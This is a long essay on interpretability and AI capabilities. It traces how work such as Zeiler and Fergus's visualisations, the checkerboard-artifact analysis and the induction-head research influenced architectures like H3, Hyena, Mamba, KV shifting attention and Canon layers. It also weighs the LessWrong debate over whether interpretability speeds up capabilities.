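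Scale is less of a problem here than in most interpretability work. Zeiler and Fergus trained on the full set of 1.3 million images and compared their network with the best classifier of the day, so their results did not have to be extrapolated from a toy model. Averaging several networks lowered the error further. Five of their networks together had an error of 15.3% on the test images, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets. A mixture of six reached 14.8%, which they called the best published result, though they acknowledged in a footnote that entrants in the 2013 contest had already beaten it.

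Filter size and stride are whole numbers, so an engineer could have found better values by trial and error, without the visualisations. Each training run took about 12 days on one graphics processor, so testing five filter sizes with three strides each would have taken 180 days on one processor, or 12 days on fifteen. The visualisations therefore probably saved time, but would have saved the least for the groups with the most hardware. Olah's later experience with InceptionV1, where someone else's random changes beat his analysis, also suggests that trial and error can substitute for this kind of insight.

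### The checkerboard pattern in generated images

Zeiler and Fergus ran filters in reverse to look inside a classifier. Other researchers used the same operation, known as *deconvolution* or transposed convolution, to generate images. A generator typically starts with a small grid of values that roughly describes a picture and enlarges it in stages. At each stage, every value in the smaller grid contributes a square patch to the larger one. By 2016 many of these models had the same flaw, a faint checkerboard pattern in their images that was visible close up, most clearly in areas of strong colour.

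*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to simple arithmetic. For example, in a single row of pixels, suppose four input values, A to D, each contribute to a window three output positions wide (the *kernel* width), and each window starts two positions after the last (the *stride*). Neighbouring windows then overlap by one position.

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
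|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that paint it | A | A | A, B | B | B, C | C | C, D | D | D |
| Number of contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the ends, positions alternately receive two contributions and one. Suppose the window's three weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, and every input has the same value *x*, as in a patch of plain colour. The output should be plain too, but positions with one contribution get *bx* and those with two get (*a* + *c*)*x*, so the row is striped unless *b* equals *a* + *c*. In a two-dimensional image, the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which produces the checkerboard.

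A network could learn weights that cancel the stripes, but Odena and colleagues found that this is difficult to do completely in practice, because the requirement rules out many otherwise useful filters and must hold across many interacting channels at once. Stacking several deconvolutions often makes the problem worse and produces patterns at several scales. The stripes are linked to strong colours because each layer has a learned constant that can supply the average colour by itself, so the deconvolution contributes most where a colour is far from average.

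One remedy is a kernel width that the stride divides evenly. With a width of 4 and a stride of 2, every position away from the ends receives two contributions. Models built this way showed milder checkerboards, but their weights could still easily produce stripes.

Odena and colleagues preferred to enlarge the grid and filter it in separate steps. The model first resizes the grid by copying each value, so that A, B, C, D becomes A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D. It then slides an ordinary filter along the result one position at a time. Each position away from the ends now receives exactly three contributions, so a plain patch gives (*a* + *b* + *c*)*x* at all of these positions, whatever the weights are. They got their best results with simple copying, had trouble with a smoother resizing method, and did not claim to have found the final solution for enlarging images.

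They tested the remedy on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. Using deconvolution only in the last layer removed the four-pixel pattern, and using resizing throughout removed both. The same differences appeared in untrained generators with random weights, which is strong evidence that the layers caused the patterns. The remedy also worked for networks that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting.

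It did not remove every source of the problem. Training passes error signals backwards through a network, and the backward step of an ordinary convolution is a deconvolution. A discriminator that moved its first-layer filters two pixels at a time could therefore create a checkerboard pattern in the generator's images through the training signal alone. Researchers who visualize what a neuron responds to had long struggled with similar noise, so the analysis was also useful for interpretability tools.

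Of the five tests, the case is clear on design and weaker on the others. The remedy follows directly from the overlap count, and later researchers working on these artifacts cited the paper for it. But Odena and colleagues showed the gain in side-by-side pictures, without benchmark scores, and said forthcoming papers from Google Brain, Google's AI research group, would provide more thorough experiments. The remedy also requires more computation. With a 3×3 filter, resizing first takes about four times as many multiplications as deconvolution with a stride of 2, because the model does all its filtering on the enlarged grid. On scale, Odena and colleagues reported that the remedy worked in a wide variety of settings, which is encouraging but hard to assess without measurements.

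The case that engineers needed this paper to find the fix is weaker still. Odena and colleagues cited a 2014 student project on generating faces for the uneven overlap, and noted that researchers had already used roughly similar resizing methods to sharpen low-resolution images. Others had tried smoothness penalties and cleaning up the images afterwards. The paper gave engineers a clear explanation and an easy change, and probably spread the remedy faster, but someone else would likely have connected the overlap problem with the resizing methods before long.

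The work also may not count as interpretability. Counting overlaps requires no trained network, and the pattern appears before training starts. This was an analysis of an architecture, so it falls outside the stricter definitions of mechanistic interpretability. It fits a cultural definition better, since Olah co-wrote the paper, which appeared in Distill, an online journal around which much of the early interpretability community gathered.

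Olah himself considered this his best candidate for a capabilities success. In his 2019 comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he found it striking that the success had less to do with raising a traditional benchmark than with "getting models to do what we intend". The two are hard to separate here, because someone who asks for a picture of a red car doesn't want a grid across the paintwork, and removing it makes the generator better at its job. The improvement is still narrow, since it applies only to models that produce images or similar grid-shaped outputs.

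Rohin Shah, another participant in that discussion, doubted that dividing such work into capabilities and alignment was the best way to think about it. His view was close to Olah's idea of deliberate design, and he added that parts assembled at random either fail or have unintended side effects. The checkerboard fits that description well. A reader of the post replied that some understanding might be more dangerous than none, if it was enough to make a system powerful but not safe. The checkerboard case doesn't help settle that disagreement, because nothing dangerous depended on it.

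### A challenge to name one advance

The argument came up again in the comments on *Request* (2023), a LessWrong post in which Nate Soares asked people to stop deliberately advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. One commenter objected that safety and capabilities research cannot be cleanly separated. The commenter wrote that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which developers in fields such as computer graphics already rely on to make progress. Another commenter demanded a single example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and wrote that the field had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" (unintended contributions to capabilities).

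Zeiler and Fergus's network comes close to meeting the challenge. It set a record on the leading benchmark of its day, and they changed its design because of what they saw inside its predecessor. Their projections count as "transparency", which is a broader term than "mechanistic interpretability". It is doubtful that the projections were "decisive", given the restored connections and the possibility of finding the same settings by trial. Even if one accepts the example, a single success from ten years earlier is compatible with a record of "pretty much zero". The checkerboard paper does not meet the challenge, because it reported no state-of-the-art result.

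By this standard, Olah picked the weaker of the two cases in 2019. His choice makes more sense if the aim is to show what understanding can achieve without trial and error. The overlap count fully explains the fault, whereas Zeiler and Fergus still had to train the revised network to find out whether their changes helped.

The challenger also proposed settling such disputes by scoring a model on general capabilities and on a safety goal, then checking which scores a given technique improves. This method would have detected Zeiler and Fergus's gain at once. It might have missed the benefit of the checkerboard remedy, which was visible in the images but not expressed as a score. It would also miss a paper that changes no model but gives someone else the idea for a better one.

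The next reply raised that last possibility, citing Hyena, which drew on the work on induction heads. The commenter said Hyena might allow models to handle much longer texts if the paper's claims were correct.

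## Induction heads and the sequence models designed to match them

Hyena is one of several designs that replace most or all of a transformer's attention with operations that need less compute. Their designers needed to know what attention can do that these replacements could not, and they got part of the answer from Anthropic's research on induction heads. This is the best-documented case of interpretability research feeding into new architectures.

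### How an induction head works

Consider the text "Tamsin Orrey waved. Tamsin", and suppose that each word is a single token. The name is invented, so a model can't have learned from its training data that "Orrey" follows "Tamsin". It can still predict "Orrey" by finding the earlier "Tamsin" and checking what came next. Transformers do this with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* reads the token one place back from each position and writes it into the current token's residual stream. The stream at "Orrey" now carries two pieces of information: this token is "Orrey", and the token before it was "Tamsin".
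2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Tamsin" forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Tamsin". The key at "Orrey" matches best, so the head gives that position most of its attention.
3. The head copies "Orrey" from that position into the final token's stream, which raises the score of "Orrey" as the next token.

This takes two layers because a head computes each attention score from only two streams, that of the current token and that of the token it might read. The stream at "Orrey" doesn't contain the information that "Tamsin" came before it until the previous-token head adds that information.

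The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked at the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter" once they had formed induction heads.

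### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

Anthropic researchers first described this circuit in two-layer models without MLP blocks. Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later made the much broader proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They suggested that the heads in large models also make approximate matches, looking for something similar to the current token and completing the text by analogy. The team followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

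They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Before a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss). By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short window, and the training loss had a bump there too. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never learned much from context.

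This coincidence was the first of six lines of evidence. For the second, Olsson and colleagues altered attention so that a single layer could perform induction. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. The third and most direct was ablation, in which removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

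The other three arguments concern larger models. The fourth is that, in a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied repeated random tokens also did more abstract work. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched sentences that followed the same template, and put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples. The fifth argument is that the copying mechanism in small models would extend naturally to approximate matches of this kind. The sixth is that the measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggests that the same mechanism operates in both.

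The evidence is weakest for large models, which matter most. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models because larger models have more heads and each test takes more compute. They rated the evidence that induction heads are responsible for *most* in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP blocks, and medium and correlational for large models. Something else that develops at the same point in training could explain the correlation. The mechanism could also change later in training while the in-context learning score stays at 0.4, so the evidence is stronger for the point when in-context learning first appears than for the finished model.

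Whether or not the broad hypothesis is true, an engineer who wants to replace attention only needs to know that transformers have this skill and that the proposed replacement lacks it. A very small model can show both.

### What state-space models lacked

A state-space model reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the *state*. In a simple version, the layer takes an input *u* at position *i*, updates its state *x* and produces an output *y*:

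- *x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ
- *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ

Training sets the matrices **A**, **B** and **C**. To generate a token, the model needs only its current state, whereas a transformer rereads the stored keys and values of every earlier token. During training, the model can process the whole sequence at once as a long convolution, so the computation for *N* tokens grows roughly as *N* log *N*, rather than *N*² as in a transformer's attention. By 2022 these models were among the best at audio and other continuous signals, but they trailed transformers on language.

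In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked whether state space models lacked an ability that language requires, or had received less tuning and hardware support than transformers. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks, drawing on Olsson and colleagues' work. In the *induction head* task, a special marker appears once in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In *associative recall*, the model must remember several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, it must answer "2".

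| Layer in the two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From the failures of the two existing state-space layers, Fu and colleagues inferred that these layers lacked two abilities: remembering a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens from different parts of the sequence. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both. It computes **Q**, **K** and **V** from its input, as attention does, and combines them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries:

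**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

SSM_shift is a state-space model whose matrix **A** moves every entry of the state down one place, so that [*a*, *b*, *c*] becomes [0, *a*, *b*]. This gives the layer an ordered record of the last few tokens. In SSM_diag, **A** is diagonal, so each entry of the state persists or fades independently and can last for the whole text. The first multiplication controls what enters this long-term memory, and the second controls when the layer reads it out.

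Fu and colleagues showed by construction that one such layer can solve associative recall. In their construction, each key has its own head, the shift delays its input by one position, and the diagonal part keeps a running sum. The table shows the head for the letter "a" at each step of the example above.

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K**: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
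| After the shift: was the last token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by **V** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Q**: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift plays the role of the previous-token head, and multiplying by **Q** does the matching. An induction head can attend to any earlier token, but H3 has to store the answer before the query arrives, in a state with limited capacity.

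### How well H3 performed

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, all with the same settings. They compared the models by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model's predictions leave for the next token, so lower is better. Two of the models were *hybrids*, which kept ordinary attention in two of their twelve layers.

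| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention in all 12 layers) | – | 20.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between state-space models and the transformer. With two attention layers, it beat the transformer by one point, the result that drew notice. But Gated State Spaces, which had barely beaten chance on the induction task, did almost as well when it was also given two attention layers, and H3's advantage over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Two attention layers probably already supply the recall that H3 was designed to add, so the part of the design that came from induction heads made little difference in the best model.

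H3 without attention also did worse on practical tasks than expected from its perplexity. With no examples in the prompt, a 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. GPT-Neo, an openly released transformer of the same size, averaged 50.8%, and the H3 hybrid averaged 53.9%.

Fu and colleagues therefore scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters and trained it on 400 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. It reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo at the same size, and averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, against 54.6%. However, they had not trained GPT-Neo themselves, so some of the difference may come from the training recipe. They did train their own transformer at 125 million parameters, and the hybrid's perplexity lead over it fell from 0.9 points after 5 billion tokens to 0.5 after 15 billion.

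A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), a paper on a newer state-space model, compared the H3 hybrids with Pythia, a newer family of open transformers, on a different set of tests. Tri Dao had also been one of the H3 paper's two lead authors. Pythia had the higher average at all four sizes (59.1% against 58.0% for the largest models). The two families used different tokenizers and slightly different model sizes, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it suggests that H3's lead depended on which transformer was the baseline.

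With 1.3 billion parameters and prompts of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid still generated text 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. This speed came from its fixed-size state, which earlier state-space models already had, not from anything researchers had learned from induction heads.

### Hyena and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3's alternation of memory and multiplication. It replaced the two state-space models with convolutions as long as the text and allowed any number of steps, so that H3 became the special case with two. A small neural network generates each convolution's filter, so a longer text does not require more parameters.

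Hyena's designers chose between versions of the model using recall and induction tasks that they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and they made the tasks much harder. On associative recall with 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, a two-layer Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. H3 had nearly solved the same task with 20 tokens, so success on an easy version is weak evidence that a design will work on real documents.

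Hyena, which has no attention layers, roughly matched a transformer on language. After 15 billion tokens of the Pile, a 355-million-parameter Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT model of the same size, and had used about 18% fewer arithmetic operations. It was still not faster at the text lengths used for these models, about 2,000 tokens, because it made poorer use of the hardware. It overtook the best implementation of attention somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast. Poli and colleagues reported results only for language models below a billion parameters, so their paper could not show whether Hyena would still match transformers at larger sizes.

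With Mamba, Gu and Dao set out to remove a limitation that H3 and Hyena shared. Both designs multiply signals together, but the memory itself follows the same fixed rule at every step, whatever the current token is. Mamba makes the rule depend on the token. In the simplest case, the new state is a mixture of the old state and the current input:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

The model computes *g*, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When *g* is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its existing state, which suits a filler word such as "um". When *g* is close to 1, it discards the old state and starts again. Gu and Dao called this *selection*.

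Mamba's designers motivated its selection mechanism with two artificial tasks. The first was the induction task, for which they cited Olsson and colleagues. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved it perfectly at over a million tokens, while no other model they tried worked beyond twice its training length, though memory limits prevented them from testing the attention models beyond 16,384 tokens. The second task, *selective copying*, requires a model to reproduce certain tokens that appear at irregular intervals among irrelevant ones. H3 scored 57.0% on it, Hyena 30.1% and Mamba 99.8%. Adding selection to a plain state-space layer, without H3's multiplications, was enough to score 97.0%.

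Mamba was a more convincing success on language than its predecessors. With equal compute, Gu and Dao matched a strong modern transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 59.1% for the Pythia model of the same size and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large. Pythia used the same training data, tokenizer and number of training tokens, but its recipe was not the strongest available.

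Mamba owes less to induction heads than H3 does. Its block is a simplified version of H3's, and Gu and Dao name the induction task as one source of their intuition. But the selective copying task, which came from older research on the memory of recurrent networks, also suggested selection, in which the update rule changes with each token. Selection itself came from work on recurrent networks too. Gu and Dao proved that the equation above, a standard gate in those networks, is a special case of it. Earlier researchers had also tried versions of selection in state-space models, but its computational demands had held it back, because a rule that changes with each token can't use the fast convolution. Gu and Dao solved this by keeping the state in the graphics processor's fastest memory, a hardware optimization unrelated to interpretability.

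### Recall tests and hybrid models

The test tasks have stayed in use longer than the designs they were first used to justify. *Zoology* (2023) studied a harder version called *multi-query associative recall*, in which the model must answer several queries about the many pairs in one sequence. It also looked for the same pattern in ordinary text from the Pile, and compared how attention, Hyena and another recurrent design, RWKV, predicted the tokens involved. Checking ordinary text matters because a skill that appears only in artificial sequences would be a poor guide to language modelling.

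Designers of recurrent layers still use this test. *Rodimus* (2024) left ordinary transformers out of its comparison because they score perfectly in every configuration. It found that recurrent models recall reliably only when their state is large enough to hold the necessary information. *Memory by Design* (2026) used the *Zoology* test to compare new layers with Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, on sequences with up to 256 pairs. Better update rules can use the state's space more efficiently, but no rule can fit an unlimited number of pairs into a fixed number of values.

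Developers have mostly responded by keeping some attention. In the usual arrangement, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes it, a few layers keep full attention so that the model can still retrieve information from long texts. The rest use *linear attention*, a broad term for layers that summarise the preceding text in a fixed-size state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) names two openly released families built this way, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite-4.0-H, with one full-attention layer for every few linear ones. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites others, including Griffin, Samba, Falcon-H1 and the 7-billion-parameter Zamba.

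*Who Asks, Who Answers* provides evidence that the linear layers in such a model contribute to recall as well as reducing computation. When the researchers removed the earliest linear layer, retrieval accuracy fell to 5% or less in every model they studied, even though all the attention layers were intact. They traced the cause to a circuit in which an early linear block preserves the identity of each token and another determines which entry the attention layer will retrieve. This resembles an induction head, where an earlier component labels the tokens so that a later one can find the right position.

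The influence of induction heads is harder to trace in these products than in the research papers. It is clearest in Granite-4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2 layers, a design developed from H3 by way of Mamba. Researchers working on hybrids still cite H3, as in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026). But the case that induction heads influenced Qwen3.5 or Granite-4.0-H rests on this line of development and the shared recall tests, since neither Alibaba nor IBM is known to have acknowledged the influence.

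### The 2023 dispute over H3

Long before these hybrids shipped, the LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* described H3 as a real example of interpretability helping capabilities, a danger that had until then seemed mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to shorten the time to advanced AI by much, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The author still concluded that there was truth in the general worry and that publishing interpretability research was "both pretty risky, and extremely valuable".

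The main reply was that no real capability advance had come from claims of this kind, and especially none that had persisted with scaling. But the same commenter added that because so few ideas in machine learning last, each failure is weak evidence about the next idea, and a single success could have a very large effect. H3 should therefore not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

Another commenter agreed that interpretability had rarely led to lasting capability gains, but said it had done just as little for alignment. By this commenter's count, far more papers had used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and all of the capabilities papers seemed to rely on Anthropic's research on transformer circuits. The commenter blamed that research's exploratory style, arguing that someone who studies transformers in general will find whatever is easiest to find, and that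 most of it will be useful for capabilities. The commenter proposed studying how models represent values instead, since any application of that work would probably be to alignment. Others replied that it was unfair to judge an ambitious attempt to understand whole models by whether it had already solved a particular safety problem.

The claim that nothing had persisted with scaling has held up well for H3 itself. Within a year, H3's lead over transformers disappeared against a better baseline, at model sizes that were small even for the time. But the claim now looks too strong for the whole line of research, since companies ship models in which most layers are recurrent, and at least one of them uses direct descendants of Mamba. The post's author also dismissed this type of architecture too quickly, although outsiders can't tell how far it has spread among the leading closed models.

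Fu and colleagues' finding that state-space models were bad at recall has held up better than their attempt to build recall into those models. Developers of hybrid models accept the finding and leave some of the recall to attention. Fu and colleagues' own results had already supported this approach, since two attention layers improved H3 by 1.4 points and Gated State Spaces by 4.2.

### H3 and its successors under the five tests

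In this case, the designers credited interpretability research about as clearly as they could have. Fu and colleagues wrote that research on the mechanisms of transformers had informed both H3's design and their choice of tasks, and the H3 and Hyena designers confirmed the influence to Hobbhahn and Chan. The LessWrong post quotes the Hyena team's acknowledgement that their work would not have been possible without earlier research, including that of Olsson and colleagues.

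H3's design also reflects interpretability research, because its shift and multiplications perform the same steps as the induction circuit. The connection is less clear for Hyena, which inherited its structure from H3. Interpretability's main contribution to Hyena was the tests its designers used to choose among convolutions. The connection is weaker still for Mamba, because a task from outside interpretability would have led to the same design change.

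The gain is real, but much of it came from causes other than the induction-head finding. The best evidence that the finding helped is H3's improvement over earlier state-space layers, which lowered perplexity from 24.0 to 21.0 under identical training settings, but H3 was still worse than a transformer. The hybrid of H3 and attention beat a transformer in a matched comparison, but so did Gated State Spaces with two attention layers. Hyena needed less arithmetic but was no faster at ordinary text lengths. Mamba's gain is the largest and best supported, but it came from the model's selection mechanism.

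Companies have trained hybrids at scale and released them as products, so they are good enough to sell, and their lower memory use counts as a capabilities gain under the definition used here. These releases do not show how a hybrid compares with an equally well-tuned transformer at the same compute, and the controlled comparisons for H3, Hyena and Mamba all used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

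The counterfactual test is the hardest for this case to pass, because nearly every ingredient has origins outside interpretability research. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used associative recall to test neural networks in 2016, five years before anyone described an induction head. Gates that control what a recurrent network remembers date from the 1990s. Modern state-space models grew out of work on memory published in 2020, and Fu and colleagues borrowed H3's general form from linear attention, published the same year. Gated State Space layers had been combined with attention some months before H3 appeared. RWKV reached competitive results with a different approach, a simplification of attention.

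Without the research on induction heads, someone would still have noticed that state-space models are bad at recalling names and numbers, and would probably have tried adding attention, since others already had. Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to think this failure mattered for language as a whole. Associative recall had been one test among many, and their paper linked it to most of what transformers learn from context. That probably led Fu and colleagues to the right weakness sooner than a search through other benchmarks would have. It seems more plausible that this saved months than years, given how many groups were then working on more efficient replacements for attention.

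## Small changes to attention suggested by induction heads

The designers of H3 and its successors used the research on induction heads to look for a replacement for attention. The same research suggests a much smaller change, keeping attention but giving it direct access to neighbouring tokens. Induction would then need one layer instead of two, because a head wouldn't have to rely on an earlier layer to record the preceding token. Several groups have changed transformers in this way, though not all of them were thinking of induction heads.

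### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues tried the change themselves in their 2022 paper. In every head, they blended each token's key with the key of the token before it:

*k*ⱼ ← σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns during training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The result is called "smeared keys".

To see why one layer is then enough, suppose the text is "Tamsin Orrey waved Tamsin", and the query at the last "Tamsin" scores 10 against the unblended key of "Tamsin" and 0 against that of any other word. The table gives the score at each position for three values of σ(α).

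| σ(α) | Tamsin | Orrey | waved | Tamsin | Attention on "Orrey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |

With ordinary attention, the head attends to the two occurrences of "Tamsin" but not to "Orrey", the word that followed. When σ(α) is 0, each position has the previous position's key, so the query matches at "Orrey". The blending doesn't change the values, so the head copies "Orrey" rather than "Tamsin".

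Olsson and colleagues made this change to test whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement in in-context learning early in training, or merely appear at the same time. If induction heads are the main cause, the improvement should now occur in one-layer models, which normally never show it, and perhaps sooner in deeper models. If they are one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

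The improvement did occur in one-layer models and came sooner in deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues rated this as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where the change to attention made less difference.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not propose smeared keys as a way to build better models, and its measurements give a reason to expect little benefit from forming induction heads sooner in large models. The heads form perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, so a model that had them from the first step would gain only that small head start, unless the change also helped in some other way.

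### KV shifting attention

Researchers at the Chinese AI company Baichuan turned the idea into a proposal for production-sized models. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, blended the values as well as the keys:

- **K̂** = α₁**K** + α₂Shift(**K**)
- **V̂** = β₁**V** + β₂Shift(**V**)

Shift gives each position the key or value of the previous token, and each head learns four coefficients that weight the shifted and unshifted keys and values. If a head uses only the shifted keys and the unshifted values, it performs induction just as a smeared-key head does when σ(α) is 0. Shifting the values instead lets a head do the reverse, finding a token and reading the one before it.

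Olsson and colleagues had published almost the same change to the keys more than two years before Xu and colleagues, who presented their design as new and wrote that few researchers had used the analysis of induction heads to modify transformers. The main differences are that Xu and colleagues' design also shifts the values and doesn't require the coefficients to add up to one.

Xu and colleagues credit interpretability research in explaining their motivation. They begin with induction heads and also draw on Elhage and colleagues' analysis of how heads in successive layers combine. From that analysis, they argue that ordinary attention wastes space because each token must store its predecessor in its residual stream in case a later token needs it, even when the predecessor doesn't help predict what comes next.

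They supported this with a proof that one layer with a single KV shifting head can perform an idealised version of induction exactly. The construction they cite for ordinary attention needs two layers and vectors twice as wide, and it only approximates the same function. They acknowledge that this comparison does not rule out a better construction for ordinary attention.

Their small experiments are more persuasive. On random sequences with repeated tokens, a one-layer KV shifting model learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer transformer with twice as many parameters. Giving the ordinary transformer four layers did not make it learn any faster. KV shifting neither helped nor hurt when models had to memorise which token follows each of about 200 fixed pairs, a task that doesn't require induction, so its benefit was specific to the skill its designers were targeting.

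Xu and colleagues reported that larger models with the change performed better or reached a given quality after less training. They trained models with 1.5, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. Such short runs favour a change that speeds up induction, because ordinary models may need 2.5 to 5 billion of those tokens to form induction heads. The longer runs, of a 2.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and a 19-billion-parameter model on 200 billion, are a better test.

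All these models were trained on Baichuan's private data, so outsiders can't repeat the training. The published settings list a single learning rate for each model size, and a baseline with its own best learning rate might have done better. Xu and colleagues released the weights of two 2.9-billion-parameter models, one with the change and one without it, so others can compare them.

### Canon layers

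Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta's research lab FAIR, proposed mixing neighbouring tokens throughout the model in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025). A *Canon layer* adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

Training sets the weights *w*, with a separate weight for each entry of the vector. This is a convolution only four tokens wide. The full design places one at each of four points in every transformer layer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. The name comes from the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a fixed delay.

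Allen-Zhu motivates the design with the pattern that defines an induction head and the same two-layer account of how attention completes it. He compares using attention over the whole text to pass information between adjacent tokens to shooting a bird with a cannon. In a small recall experiment with 500-token sequences, a transformer with one ordinary layer could do the task, but inefficiently. It needed vectors with at least 128 dimensions, while 16 were enough with a second layer or with Canon layers.

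This is effectively the induction circuit, though the paper doesn't call it that. Allen-Zhu cites neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olsson and colleagues, in this paper or its sequel. The 2025 paper instead credits earlier experiments, in which simple averages of nearby tokens worked surprisingly well on artificial grammars, and the convolution code that Mamba and other models had taken from H3.

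Allen-Zhu did not use recall to choose the design either. The 2025 paper rules out associative recall as a test because small, shallow models solve it too easily, and instead uses harder artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links from one item to another. On one version, a standard transformer scored close to zero on chains of four links, while the same model with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-link chains right. Placing Canon only in the first layer gave only a small part of the gain on such multi-step tasks, so most of the benefit came from later layers. That is hard to explain if Canon layers merely replace the first step of induction.

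### Canon layers in larger models

In early tests on transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, any gain from Canon layers was smaller than the variation between runs with different random starting points. The sequel, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), reports much longer training runs. The table compares transformers with and without the Canon recipe. The last column shows how much less training text the Canon model needed to match the plain model's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

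| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

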